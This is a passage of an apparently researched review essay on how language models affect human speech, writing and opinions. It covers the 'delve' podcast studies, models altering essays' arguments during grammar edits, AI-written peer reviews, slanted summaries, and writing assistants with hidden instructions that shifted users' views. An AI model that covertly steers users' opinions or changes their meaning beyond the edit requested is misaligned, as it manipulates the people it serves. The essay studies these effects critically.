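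In the real study, the researchers matched monthly data over six years, and a computer chose the weights. The largest donors for "delve" were "arc", "dose", "convey", "trauma" and "Mars", which together made up 82% of the mix. These words look arbitrary because the researchers matched on past frequency and avoided similar meanings. A synonym such as "explore" would be a bad donor. If people started saying "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" would become rarer, the control would fall with it, and the effect on "delve" would look too large. For the same reason, the researchers only used donors that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

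In science and technology podcasts, the frequency of "delve" was about 44% above its synthetic control in months 13 to 18 after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%).

The use of unrelated words such as "Mars" also rises and falls, so a mix of them could drift away from "delve" by chance. To test how often this happens, the researchers ran placebo tests. They treated each of the 100 words in the donor pool as if it were the word ChatGPT favoured, and built a synthetic control for it from the others. Then they compared the control's error before and after the release. For "delve", the average squared error was about four times as large after the release. None of the 100 placebo words had as large an increase. "Delve" therefore ranked first out of 101 words, which gives a *p*-value of 1/101, or about 0.01, the smallest possible with 100 placebos.

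The result held under several changes to the method, though the statistical evidence was sometimes weaker. When the researchers dropped the rules about synonyms and ChatGPT's preferences and took the words with the closest trajectories, the *p*-value was 0.05.

### Thirty-six words

"Delve" became famous because its use had surged, so it is a poor basis on its own for judging the effect on speech. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 3,535 words and compared the change in each word's use with its marker score, which measures how strongly GPT models favour the word when they edit text. Nobody knows exactly which models and instructions people were using in 2023, so the researchers averaged the scores over 1,000 random mixtures of three early models, three prompts and three collections of scientific abstracts.

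After the release, the use of 28 of the 36 words in the top 1% accelerated relative to their synthetic controls, and the use of the other eight slowed. The change was distinguishable from zero for 13 of the 28 and two of the eight. The rise was concentrated in the words with the highest scores, and it remained when the researchers excluded "delve".

The average effect was modest. The 36 words gained 0.030 a year on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 11% after 18 months. The paper also reports that the typical word reached around 50% above its control, but that figure measures each word at its peak. "Delve" is clearly an extreme case even among the words most characteristic of ChatGPT.

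The list includes "showcase", "intricacies", "crucial" and "thorough", but no moral words such as "harm" or "fair", so the study doesn't measure whether people have started using moral words differently.

### Other reasons the words might have risen

ChatGPT may have favoured words that were already becoming more common. The synthetic control accounts for a steady rise, because the donors have to match it, but not for a rise that was about to accelerate anyway. The researchers therefore tested whether the trend in the 36 words had changed at any of 28 earlier dates, all at least 18 months before ChatGPT's release. On average it hadn't, and the change at the real release date was larger than at any of the 28. The earlier dates were only a month apart and each test covered 18 months, so the tests overlap heavily and amount to far fewer than 28 independent ones. Still, if the use of these words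 tended to accelerate without ChatGPT, we would expect some sign of it before November 2022.

Changes in topic are harder to rule out. Technology podcasts talked much more about AI after ChatGPT, and words like "GPU" and "Python" became more common along with the subject, even though ChatGPT doesn't use them unusually often. Yakura and colleagues argue that their marker words have no obvious connection to language models. This is convincing for "delve" and "meticulous", but less so for "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "surpassed", which are all among the 12 words with the clearest changes. People discussing a new AI system might well call it groundbreaking or say it has surpassed the old one. "Delve" became more common in education and business podcasts, which is some evidence that a change in topic didn't cause its rise.

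The speakers also changed, because the researchers drew a new sample of episodes for each quarter. Leaving out the ten channels that used "delve" most made almost no difference to its rise, so the rise didn't come from a small group of shows. But newer podcasts might have attracted hosts who speak more formally. Those hosts would say "meticulous" and "intricate" more often without saying "arc" or "Mars" more often, so the synthetic control wouldn't account for the change.

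The study also found that the words ChatGPT removes when it edits text did not become rarer in podcasts. This counts against the idea that the hosts had simply become more formal, because they would then presumably have used fewer informal words, which are probably the kind ChatGPT tends to edit out. The result fits better with people picking up particular words they had come across, since reading text that lacks a word gives them nothing to copy and no strong reason to stop using it.

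Transcription errors are a minor concern. The researchers used the same program throughout, and although it gets about 5% of words wrong, a constant error rate can't produce a jump after a particular date. They also used a language model to discard occurrences with the wrong meaning. For example, ChatGPT uses "swift" unusually often, but in podcasts the word often refers to Taylor Swift.

### A smaller study of podcasts

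In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek searched 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts for 34 marker words that had surged in writing, and found 20 of them. They took the same number of episodes of each podcast from before and after 2022, which helps keep the speakers similar.

Fourteen of the 20 marker words became more common and six became rarer. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "crucial" fell by 25% and "realm" by 18%. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the 44% in the larger study, but people said it only about 30 times before 2022 and 50 times after, so the increase was not statistically significant. The researchers tracked 87 synonyms of these words for comparison, and about half became more common while the rest became rarer.

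Their overall test found a significant increase in the marker words, but it averages the proportional change in each word and limits how much the common words can count. The combined frequency of the 20 words rose by 4%, from 214 to 223 per million. Without "significant", which rose by 17%, and "align", which rose by 37%, the total fell by 3%. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek think the rise in "align" may be due to conversations about aligning AI with human values.

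Equal numbers of episodes also contained unequal amounts of speech. AI researcher Lex Fridman's interview podcast supplied 21% of the words before 2022 and 31% after, because its episodes got longer. This alone could have brought in more talk about AI. The researchers used podcasts' own transcripts where these were published, and podcasts may have changed how they produced them, perhaps by having a language model tidy them up.

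Anderson, Galpin and Juzek acknowledge their study's main limitation: they could only compare before with after, and have no estimate of what would have happened without language models. The study is independent evidence that a few marker words have become more common in speech, but it would be weak on its own. It also shows that the change in speech is tiny compared with the change in scientific writing, where "delve" had reached many times its expected frequency by 2024. This supports the view that most of the change in writing comes from people using a tool.

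### What a few minutes with a chatbot can do

These recordings don't show who used ChatGPT, and a speaker who said "delve" in 2024 may never have opened it. To show that talking to a chatbot can change how someone speaks, Yakura and colleagues needed an experiment. They registered their plan in advance so that they couldn't adjust the analysis to suit the results.

This was the picture-guessing game with 496 players, in which a chatbot used one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "couch" and "sofa", "fix" and "repair", or "shiny" and "glossy". In each of 12 rounds, the player saw six pictures and questioned the chatbot to find out which one it was describing. The player then described the right picture aloud. Each of the chatbot's assigned words was relevant in four rounds.

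During the game, players used a word 61% of the time when the chatbot used it and 17% of the time when the chatbot used its synonym, a difference of 44 percentage points. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described new pictures for an imagined future player, and the difference was 36 points. Finally, they saw pictures of the nine things and chose which of the two words they would rather use for each. They picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no influence.

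Random assignment rules out most of the alternative explanations that weaken the podcast study. The players didn't have a script, and the topics were the same whichever synonym the chatbot used. The result also can't be due to words that were already becoming popular, because the chatbot used each word with some players and its synonym with others.

It is less clear how much the experiment explains about "delve". Unusually for a chatbot, this one was instructed never to repeat a player's word, so if a player said "couch", it was to answer with "sofa". Players had also practised the words aloud before the test, which few people do with a chatbot's answers. The last descriptions were for someone else playing the same game, so some players may have treated the chatbot's words as the right labels to use in it. Only 15 of the 496 players reported noticing the pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary,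 so few were consciously copying it, but people can follow a game's conventions without thinking about them.

The chatbot may also have influenced people's word choice no more than a human partner would have. The researchers note that people influence each other's word choice by a similar amount in conversation. No group played with a human partner, so the experiment didn't test whether people copy a machine more or less readily than a person.

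The main gap in this evidence is that the researchers tested the players only a few minutes after the game. They interpret the result as entrenchment, but a word that someone has just heard and said is easier to retrieve for a while, whether or not it stays in their vocabulary. Testing the same people a week later would help to tell the difference. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change which familiar word a person chooses over a few minutes, and the podcasts suggest that something similar happened over many months. Nobody has yet followed the same speakers to see whether the short-term change becomes a long-term one.

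According to *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, such a study would track speakers over time, record how much AI-generated language they encounter, and check how their own word choices change.

### Why did people stop saying "delve"?

The rise of "delve" in podcasts didn't last. The gap between its frequency and that of its synthetic control peaked around mid-2024 and then closed. By the winter of 2025–2026, "delve" was less common than its control in every group of podcasts.

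| Podcasts | Months 13–18 after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

Most of the later intervals include zero. For science and technology, the safe conclusion is that use of "delve" returned to roughly the level it would have had anyway.

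Newer models or deliberate avoidance could explain the change, as with the fall of "delve" in writing. When GPT-3.5 edited scientific abstracts, it multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380. GPT-4o, which OpenAI made free to use in May 2024, multiplied them by about 40, and GPT-5 made the word slightly rarer than in the originals. At about the same time, the press and social media were making "delve" a well-known sign of AI writing, so, as Han points out, the podcast data can't separate the two explanations.

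The timing is some evidence that avoidance mattered. When "delve" began to fall in mid-2024, the leading chatbot was still using it far more than people do. If only exposure mattered, the word would probably have levelled off or grown more slowly rather than dropped straight away. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above their controls, although GPT-5 has stopped overusing most of the words that earlier models favoured. These words never became as notorious as "delve", so speakers had less reason to drop them.

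In the sports podcasts and the general sample, "delve" never clearly rose, yet the estimates show it falling by more than a third, which is puzzling. Perhaps people who had always said "delve" stopped using it to avoid sounding like a chatbot. Or the synthetic control may have become unreliable, since by then it was projecting more than three years beyond the data the researchers had fitted it to. A rise in the popularity of only a few donor words would then be enough to make "delve" look as if it had declined.

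If avoidance was the main cause, people can reverse this kind of influence quickly, but only for words they have learned to recognise. It would be harder to reverse the influence of an argument or a tone that a model supplied, because there is no single word to listen for.

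## Do models change what a text argues, or only its wording?

To tell whether a model has changed what a text argues, researchers have to compare the text with what its author would have written alone. Counting marker words can't show this. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tried to make this comparison with essays that people wrote for an experiment, student essays that models edited, and reviews of scientific papers.

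### An essay about money

The researchers asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" 55 of them could use a chatbot, and the other 45 could use neither a chatbot nor the internet. Many of the 55 hardly used the chatbot, so the researchers split them into heavy users, who had it write much of the essay, and light users, who ignored it or only asked it for information or advice. Judging from the reported statistics, about 26 were heavy users.

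GPT-4o then judged whether each essay answered yes, answered no or stayed neutral. Neutral essays were 68.9% more common among heavy users than among people without a chatbot. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 17% or from 50% to 84%. If the researchers tested the share of neutral essays directly, their test statistic suggests that roughly 42% of essays by people without a chatbot were neutral, compared with roughly 71% of those by heavy users.

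The paper gives two *p*-values for this result, 0.017 and 0.036, and the smaller one matches the test statistic. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither is strong evidence because the researchers also tested creativity, voice, satisfaction and several types of argument.

A bigger problem is that the heavy users selected themselves. The researchers assigned the chatbot at random, but the 55 people who had it decided how much to use it. People with no particular view about money have more reason to let a chatbot write the essay than people with firm views, so the heavy users might have written more neutral essays even without it. It is safer to compare all 55 with the 45 people who had no chatbot. If the light users were neutral about as often as those 45, this comparison would roughly halve the difference, and with only 100 essays it might no longer be distinguishable from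 chance.

Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people into heavy and light users before running their analysis, so they couldn't choose whichever split gave the most striking result. But they based the sorting partly on the finished essays, so an essay that sounded like a chatbot wrote it may have been more likely to count as heavy use. Carefully balancing both sides is one thing that makes an essay sound that way.

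The stance results also depend on the judgment of a model, GPT-4o. One person without a chatbot wrote that money can lead to happiness "for some people", provided it meets real needs. Human readers could disagree about whether that is a yes or a neutral answer. GPT-4o might be more likely to label such an answer neutral when the essay is impersonal, which would make a change in style look like a change in stance.

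Even if the judgments are right, a neutral essay doesn't show that its writer was neutral. The questionnaires before the task covered writing habits and attitudes to AI, but not views on money and happiness. One heavy user asked the chatbot for ideas, then told it to write an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The researchers describe the finished essay as neutral and balanced, yet it follows the thesis the user requested. The user may have held this view all along or taken it from the chatbot's list of ideas, which included a similar one.

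The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a chatbot rated theirs, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. These ratings are evidence only of what people thought of their essays.

Heavy users also gave different kinds of reasons in their essays. They relied more on statistics and expert opinion and used about half as many pronouns, which suggests fewer stories from their own lives. Two of the published examples cite the same 2010 study, which found that happiness stops rising at an income of around $75,000. A writer who cites that study instead of describing her own debts makes a different argument, even if she reaches the same answer.

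### Editing essays about self-driving cars

The researchers did the prompting themselves in their next study to avoid self-selection. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that people had drafted in 2021 and then revised after feedback from an expert. These revisions show how people changed their drafts before ChatGPT existed.

The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku with five different instructions: revise the essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise it for grammar, finish it from the first paragraph alone, or expand on its ideas. They call the rewrite at a similar length a "minimal" edit, though the instruction could reasonably be read as allowing changes to every sentence. They ran each instruction with and without the expert's feedback.

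To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used an embedding program, which turns a text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The list gives each essay a position in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The researchers plotted the essays on a flat map, using the two directions in which they differed most, and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The writers' own revisions produced short arrows pointing in many directions, while the models' revisions produced longer arrows that mostly pointed the same way. This result is also relevant to whether people who use models write more alike.

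Asking only for grammar edits moved the essays much less than the other instructions did. On one version of the map, GPT-5 mini and Gemini moved the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05 when they edited for grammar, and by 0.24 to 0.35 when they rewrote them at a similar length. Even so, Abdulhai and colleagues stress that the grammar edits moved the essays more than human revisions did.

The researchers measured changes in wording separately, with a quantity called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each word, let *p* be its share of all the words in the first draft, *q* its share in the revision, and *m* the average of the two. The divergence is

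½ × sum of *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ × sum of *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

where each sum runs over all the words in that draft. It is 0 if both drafts use the same words in the same proportions and 1 if they have no words in common. For example, changing "driving is calming" to "driving is relaxing" replaces one word in three and gives a divergence of one third. The authors' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude Haiku, which changed the essays least, averaged 0.48 when it made general revisions with the expert's feedback, and many of GPT-5 mini's revisions scored above 0.7.

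Neither measure shows directly whether the argument changed. The divergence treats replacing "relaxing" with "calming" the same as replacing "dangerous" with "safe", and adding "not" to the main claim barely changes the score. Embeddings are better at recognising synonyms, but they also respond to style. Removing an essay's anecdotes and first-person pronouns could change its embedding a lot even if the essay still defends the same conclusion.

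GPT-5 mini, asked to revise one essay for grammar, kept the writer's decision not to buy a self-driving car but changed her reasons and their relative weight. Her essay began with a car accident that injured her roommate's friends. She concluded that she was wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one, because she found driving calming and enjoyable, and added that individuals are responsible for making informed decisions on the road. The model made several changes that didn't correct her grammar. It introduced the point about responsibility with "More importantly", which ranks it above her enjoyment of driving, and added a closing sentence about "new risks and uncertainties that give me pause". Earlier in the essay, it changed "one point" in favour of self-driving cars to "one strong argument".

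The other instructions produced larger changes. In its general revision, GPT-5 mini wrote that the author supported "the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", which she had not said. When it expanded the essay, it added "I will never forget how ordinary that trip felt", although the author hadn't been in the car.

However, the author's own revision changed her argument even more. After the expert's feedback, she added a thesis that society should not popularise self-driving cars, partly because they would destroy jobs. Her revision moved the essay towards firm opposition, while the model's moved it towards cautious support. So whether a changed argument is a problem depends on whether the author chose the change. The example also shows a weakness of the map, since a person can reverse an essay's argument by adding a few paragraphs and leaving most of the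 text unchanged.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that models often changed an essay's conclusion and tended to move essays towards support for self-driving cars. Their evidence is mainly examples like these, so it is hard to say how often this happened.

The changes in grammar and tone are easier to count. In general revisions, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the first drafts, while the writers' own revisions usually changed either count by less than 5%. To measure emotion, the researchers counted words from a standard list that links words to feelings. Positive words rose by 37% to 54%, words linked to trust by 17% to 53%, and negative words by 24% to 38%. The list ignores context, so "safe" counts the same in "not safe" as alone. The increase in both positive and negative words suggests that the models made the language more emotional overall.

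In all of these results, the writers never saw the models' edits, so they couldn't reject them. Röttger and colleagues' participants could edit what a model wrote for them and usually didn't, which suggests that writers would keep many such changes. But a person who asks for grammar corrections may check the result more carefully than someone who asks for a whole paragraph.

### Peer reviews at a machine learning conference

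Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether people take more care when their professional reputation is at stake. They looked at reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. Reviewers score each paper and explain its strengths and weaknesses, and senior researchers can see who wrote each review. Pangram, a commercial detector, classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as fully AI-generated.

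The researchers selected around 9,000 papers that each had one review classified as entirely human and one as entirely AI-generated. Because each pair of reviews concerns the same paper, differences in paper quality can't explain differences between the two groups of reviews.

The AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13. The paper's abstract describes this difference as a full point and its main text as 10%, but the averages differ by 0.30 points, or about 7%. Since the available scores are two points apart, this is equivalent to raising roughly one review in seven by one step.

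The reasons differed more. GPT-4o picked out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review and sorted them into categories.

| Point made in the review | Human reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Lack of clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Limited generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
| Limited scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |
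| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |

Some of the paper's relative percentages make small differences look large. AI-written reviews were 136% more likely to praise reproducibility, but only about 4% of them did so, compared with 2% of human reviews. The difference in clarity matters more because clarity is one of the most common things human reviewers discuss. AI-written reviews criticize the writing less often, perhaps because a model can follow a badly written paper more easily than a tired reviewer can.

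This comparison is observational. Reviewers who have a model write their reviews may be busier, less expert or more lenient than those who don't, so their reviews might have differed even without it.

It is also unclear how many of these reviews a model wrote. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of automated scoring of papers, notes that the 21% figure is an industry estimate that has not been peer reviewed. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) examines 58 reviews that authors had accused of being AI-generated. Pangram classified 86% of them as fully AI-generated, so the detector often agrees with authors' suspicions, but both could be reacting to the same style.

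*Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's EditLens classified 24% of the reviews as AI-generated and 32% as human reviews that a model had refined. Sem-Detect, which analyzes the meaning of a review, classified 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. If Sem-Detect is more accurate, many of the reviews that EditLens classified as AI-generated contain a person's opinions in a model's words.

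In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), researchers had models review ICLR papers without a human reviewer. GPT-5 gave an average score of 6.8, and two open models gave 7.9, while human reviewers gave 4.3. AI-written reviews at the real conference averaged 4.43, far lower than would be expected if reviewers had simply copied a model's score. These reviewers may have used different models or asked for harsher reviews. But perhaps most of them chose the score themselves and had the model write the justification. If so, the models changed the reasons for a verdict much more than the verdict in this case too.

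The scores in AI-written reviews also matched the final decisions less closely than human scores did. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* examined 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap narrowed to 80% against 75%. This doesn't prove that the human scores were better, because the decision-makers read the reviews and may have ignored those that looked AI-generated.

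A model's choice of criteria isn't always a drawback for authors. AAAI, another large AI conference, added official AI-generated reviews in a pilot. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents preferred these to human reviews on several measures, including technical accuracy, but found that the AI reviews had trouble judging which problems mattered most. That fits the ICLR results, in which AI-written reviews raised more technical limitations and discussed a paper's relevance less.

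### Summaries

People often read a model's summary instead of the original text, so a change in framing could affect readers who never asked for help with writing. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

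Complete reversals were rare. Summaries of news interviews mostly moved between negative and neutral, in both directions, and summaries of product reviews mostly moved from positive to neutral. A negative product review became a positive summary in only about 1% to 2% of cases.

Some of the 21.86% may be errors by the model that assigned the labels. If it mislabelled 10% of texts at random, about 18% of the pairs would appear to change even if every summary were faithful. But it would probably make similar errors on an original and its summary, which would produce fewer false changes. The four models were also small or old by 2026 standards, so current ones may do better.

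A summary with neutral sentiment can still frame an issue by selecting facts that favour one side. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) therefore used expert labels to check whether news summaries presented an issue from a particular angle. Models sometimes added a framing that the human-written summary of the same article lacked, including for articles on science and public health.

The direction of the change seems to depend on the material. *Soft Deception by Design*, a presentation on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that AI summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews, especially for hotels with low ratings. The gap may be larger for those hotels partly because they have more room to look better. Zhai and Ching (2026) describe another mechanism in *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*. Amazon's summaries pick out themes that recur across reviews, and fake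 reviews tend to resemble each other, so their praise is more likely to appear in the summary. Sellers who manipulated reviews also improved their sales rank more than competitors after Amazon introduced the summaries. Sales rank reflects what shoppers bought, but these sellers may have changed their prices or advertising at the same time.

The San Diego researchers tested the effect on readers directly by showing 70 people either product reviews or model-written summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that readers of the summaries were 32% more likely to buy. The difference is actually 32 percentage points, since ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* gives the shares as 84% for summaries and 52% for reviews. However, MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased* explains that the researchers had looked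 for extreme cases, such as negative reviews that a model had turned into positive ones. If only one or two summaries in a hundred change a review this much, the average effect on shoppers must be much smaller. The participants also only said what they would buy and didn't spend any money.

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on opinions. They showed 2,004 people mock search results about one of four debated health topics. Some saw an AI summary that emphasised benefits, some saw one that emphasised harms, and a control group saw no summary. Compared with the control group, the summaries moved attitudes about a quarter of a standard deviation in the direction they emphasised. Summaries that emphasised harms also reduced people's intention to act and their support for related policies, but the effects of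 summaries that emphasised benefits on these two measures were small enough to be due to chance.

This attitude shift is a result about people. Xu and colleagues chose which side each summary took, so their experiment shows how much a one-sided summary can influence its readers. It doesn't show how often such summaries appear in real search results, which is a question about text.

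## Does writing or talking with an opinionated model change what people believe?

The readers in Xu and colleagues' experiment changed their attitudes after seeing a summary the researchers had slanted. Someone who writes with an assistant also has to accept, change or ignore each suggestion, and she puts her name to the result. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on whether writing this way changes the writer's own beliefs.

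The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a reply of at least five sentences to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words one at a time by pressing tab. The assistant was built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. For half of these writers, the model had a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad.

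One instruction at the start wasn't enough, because the model tended to produce text agreeing with writers who argued firmly for the other side. So the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Human judges found that 86% of the full sentences the model then suggested supported the intended side.

Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue in their essays that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, each assistant shifted the opinion expressed in the essays by about half a standard deviation.

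Afterwards, the writers answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said yes, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Both shifts are less than half the size of the change in the essays. This comparison is rough because the two scales differ, but judging the writers' opinions by their essays would have greatly overestimated how much those opinions had changed.

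Some of the gap comes from people accepting suggestions to save time. People who finished in under 160 seconds wrote essays that leaned further towards the assistant's side than people who took four to six minutes did. But on average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words.

Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel bound to defend it. They relied on random assignment to make the groups comparable. After the task, the researchers asked the writers what they had believed beforehand, and these answers also differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the groups did start out alike, some writers must have remembered their old opinion as closer to the assistant's than it was. Asking people whether an assistant has changed their mind is therefore unreliable.

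### Standardized tests, the death penalty and fracking

Opinions about social media are easy to influence, and the researchers chose the topic partly because few people have entrenched views on it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on more divisive questions, with 2,582 people.

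In the first experiment, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group wrote without help. Another had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, which suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered questions about testing, mixed with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

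People who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote without help. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale, which ran from 1 for "no" to 5 for "yes", with 3 for "not sure". The average would shift by half a point if every second person moved one step, for example from "not sure" to a weak yes. The standard deviation on this scale can't exceed two points, which would require half the group to answer 1 and the other half 5. So the shift was nearly a quarter of a standard deviation at minimum, and probably more.

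The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the suggestions, which leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards its side, while the control group's opinions did not change.

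The second experiment is more convincing because it recorded each person's starting opinion. The first covered one topic and pushed opinions in only one direction, so by itself it can't rule out that writing with any assistant makes people more favourable towards whatever they are writing about. The 2023 experiment makes this unlikely, since its two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions on the same question.

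A rating on a five-point scale also shows little about how someone's thinking changed. When one person began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual punishment". A reader of this suggestion might start to apply the word "cruel" to executions, or she might already have thought them cruel and now give that more weight. Her rating could move from 3 to 4 in either case.

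### Why writing might change a belief

These shifts have several possible explanations. The simplest is that the assistant gave people arguments they hadn't considered. Someone who learns of a good reason to support standardized tests may support them more, whether it came from an assistant or a newspaper column.

Another explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead author, described three versions of this idea to Dolan. Suppose a teacher who doubts standardized tests has written three sentences in their favour. She may feel uncomfortable about the mismatch and adjust her opinion to fit the essay, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. If she had no firm opinion, she may infer from the essay that she favours tests, which is called self-perception. Or the reasons for testing may be the first to come to mind when she reaches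 the survey, because she has just spent several minutes on them. This last effect, called biased scanning, would presumably wear off fastest, since she only needs to think of the reasons on the other side.

People may also treat the suggestions as a sign of what others think. Autocomplete usually offers common phrases, so if it keeps completing "standardized tests are" with praise, a writer might assume most people approve of them. Writers might also defer to the assistant as an expert. Jakesch and colleagues found that 84% of writers who agreed with the assistant thought it was knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed thought it wasn't.

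The assistant changed people's opinions more than reading a fixed list of arguments did, which suggests that new arguments alone don't explain its effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing.

This is a reasonable conclusion, but the two groups differed in other ways too. People saw the list once, before the task, and could skim it. The suggestions appeared one at a time, mid-sentence, while the writer was deciding what to say next, and they came closer to the survey. So the assistant may have been more persuasive because people paid more attention to its arguments or remembered them better, rather than because they wrote them down. To isolate the effect of writing, researchers could show everyone the same suggestions at the same moments but let only half of them use the suggestions in their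 essays.

In the first experiment, about 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions also shifted. This is hard to explain if people are persuaded only by what they write. These people were not a random subset, but the selection probably made a shift harder to find. In the 2023 experiment, writers who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions, so the people who accepted nothing were probably more sceptical of testing from the start. They may still have put the assistant's arguments in their own words, in which case self-persuasion could have played a part.

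Jakesch and colleagues offer another argument against the idea that new information explains the whole effect. People persuaded by arguments should shift gradually, but the assistant's influence was visible from the first sentence of the essays and stayed about the same until the last. However, the first sentence may have leaned towards the assistant's side because the assistant supplied part of it. The study measured writers' opinions only at the end, so the essays tell us little about when those opinions changed.

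None of these experiments directly tested whether apparent consensus changes people's opinions. Researchers could do so by telling some people that the suggestions reflect what most writers say and others that they come from a single anonymous author. Exposure to arguments and self-persuasion both seem to contribute, but how much each contributes is unknown. Reading alone can change attitudes, as Xu and colleagues' summaries did among people who wrote nothing.

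### Noticing the bias doesn't seem to help

Most people didn't realise that the assistants were one-sided. In the 2026 study, about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of writers who already agreed with the assistant noticed that it was unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed, presumably because people are slower to question an argument when they like its conclusion.

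In the second 2026 experiment, telling people about the bias didn't reduce the shift, whether the researchers warned them before they wrote or told them straight afterwards. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on both studies, said "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

The experiment divided its 1,097 participants among four topics as well as the different warnings, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, such as a warning that cut the shift by a fifth. Williams-Ceci was also more cautious at one point when she told Dolan that telling people about the bias didn't "reliably" reduce its influence.

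The failure of the warnings is some evidence that people weren't deferring to the assistant as an expert. If they had changed their views because they trusted it, learning that it was biased should have moved at least some of them back. The failure fits better with self-persuasion, since a warning doesn't change what people wrote in their own essays. But it also fits with people finding the arguments good. Whether an execution violates the constitution doesn't depend on who raised the point or why, so someone who finds that argument convincing has no particular reason to drop it on learning that the assistant was biased. The bias is a reason to wonder what the assistant left out, but the warnings apparently didn't prompt people to do that, or not enough to matter.

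*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with political chatbots. In the study, 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to respond as a liberal, as a conservative or neutrally. Of those given a biased version, 54% recognised the bias afterwards, and their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who didn't. This comparison is less reliable than the one with warnings because the researchers didn't control who noticed the bias. Someone the chatbot has just persuaded may be less inclined to call it biased.

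Fisher and colleagues also found weak evidence that people who said they knew more than most about AI were harder to influence. The pattern was clear only among Democrats and only on some topics, and the researchers describe it as a hypothesis to test. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, later found no such effect of familiarity with language models among 1,523 Americans.

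### Could people have been playing along?

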